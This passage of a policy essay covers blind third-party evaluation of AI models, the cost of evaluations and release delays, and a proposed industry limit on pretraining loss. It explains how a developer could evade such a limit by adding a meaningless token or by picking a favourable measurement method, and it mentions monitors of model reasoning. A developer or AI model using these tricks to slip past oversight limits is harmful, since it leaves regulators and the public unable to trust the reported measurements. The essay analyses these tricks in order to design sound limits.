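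Publishing test questions lets later models train on them. Keeping them secret protects the test but prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key, as happened with FrontierMath. A third party can hold the questions, run the test on every developer's model and publish only the scores. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that does this with blind data, at first for models that handle both images and text.

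Blind tests can expose their questions to the developer, because a tester who uses the developer's API sends the questions to the developer's servers. The tester then needs secure hardware, a fresh set of questions for the next test, or an agreement that the developer won't keep the data. The tester should also publish old questions after replacing them, so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

Cost matters most for small developers. Suppose an evaluator's time costs $10,000 a week. An assessment the size of METR's at Anthropic, with two and a half people for eleven weeks, would cost $275,000 in staff time. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford that, but it could ruin a start-up, so SB 53's revenue threshold is sensible. For the largest companies, a shortage of qualified, independent evaluators is a bigger obstacle than money. The EU code excuses companies that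 search for such evaluators and find none.

Outside checks can also slow a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event for an earlier version of the June order because he feared it would interfere with America's lead over China. If the best models gain 16.6 ECI points a year, as Epoch AI calculated, a one-month delay sets a developer back about 1.4 points. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points at launch, or about six weeks of progress. A two-month delay could therefore lose a company first place, which helps explain why companies resist delays. Customers, however, would get a model only slightly weaker than the one they might have had.

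Much disclosure doesn't require delaying a model's release. A company can release a model on schedule and publish its question-level results two weeks later. Similarly, the EU code already lets a company acting in good faith send its full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report on time. Delaying a release is easier to justify when a company claims that a dangerous model is safe, because a correction after release may come too late.

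### Limits based on pretraining loss

These arguments matter more if companies use their own measurements to decide what they may build. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data, he also proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal the next day in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

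Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross a training limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants shared norms for testing such models and shared standards of transparency. The full passage appears in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the idea to the White House accord, under which the companies had agreed to develop common standards.

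Today a company looks better if its loss is low. If such a limit barred it from training models below a loss of 0.70, it would have a reason to report one that is too high, which is very easy to arrange.

Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.69. The developer adds one meaningless token to its vocabulary and makes the model give that token 2% of the probability at every step. The probability of each correct token falls by 2%, and because −ln 0.98 is 0.02, the loss rises to 0.71, which satisfies the limit. Anyone who removes the extra token and rescales the other probabilities gets the original model back, with all its abilities.

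Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an even simpler example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. They think auditors would notice such obvious tricks. To catch subtler ones, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

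Differences between tokenizers could also decide who breaches a limit on loss per token, even if no company chose its tokenizer to evade the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since measuring loss per byte removes this problem, but the companies would have to agree on that adjustment before anyone knew whom it favoured.

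An error of only 0.02 would equal about seven weeks of progress at METR's recent rate for OpenAI, or eleven months at the rate before 2026.

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can easily worsen it without weakening the model, and a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

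OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Lorica also mentions Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the pause finding better training methods, then make very fast progress once the limit was lifted or if someone broke it.

Anthropic would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but outsiders would find them harder to verify than loss. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. A company near a limit of 2 could therefore choose a method that let it honestly report being above or below the limit.

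Pachocki's post acknowledges most of the problems with loss, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none, because companies could improve the rule over time and add other rules. Stein-Perlman disagrees in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and would rather cap computing power or require a delay before deployment. A loss limit is based on a model's ability after training, so a developer can comply with it while continuing to accumulate better methods.

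Who takes the measurement matters more than where the limit is set. Larsen and colleagues note that OpenAI's post doesn't name an adjudicator, and think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a common test text. That party should keep the text secret until each model has finished training, measure loss per byte itself, and have the right to report a breach publicly without the company's approval. It would also need access to unreleased base models, which almost no outsider has today.

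Existing law would provide only weak support. If a large developer wrote the limit into the framework it publishes under SB 53, a materially false statement about complying with it could violate the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026, and $1 million is about 0.003% of $30 billion.
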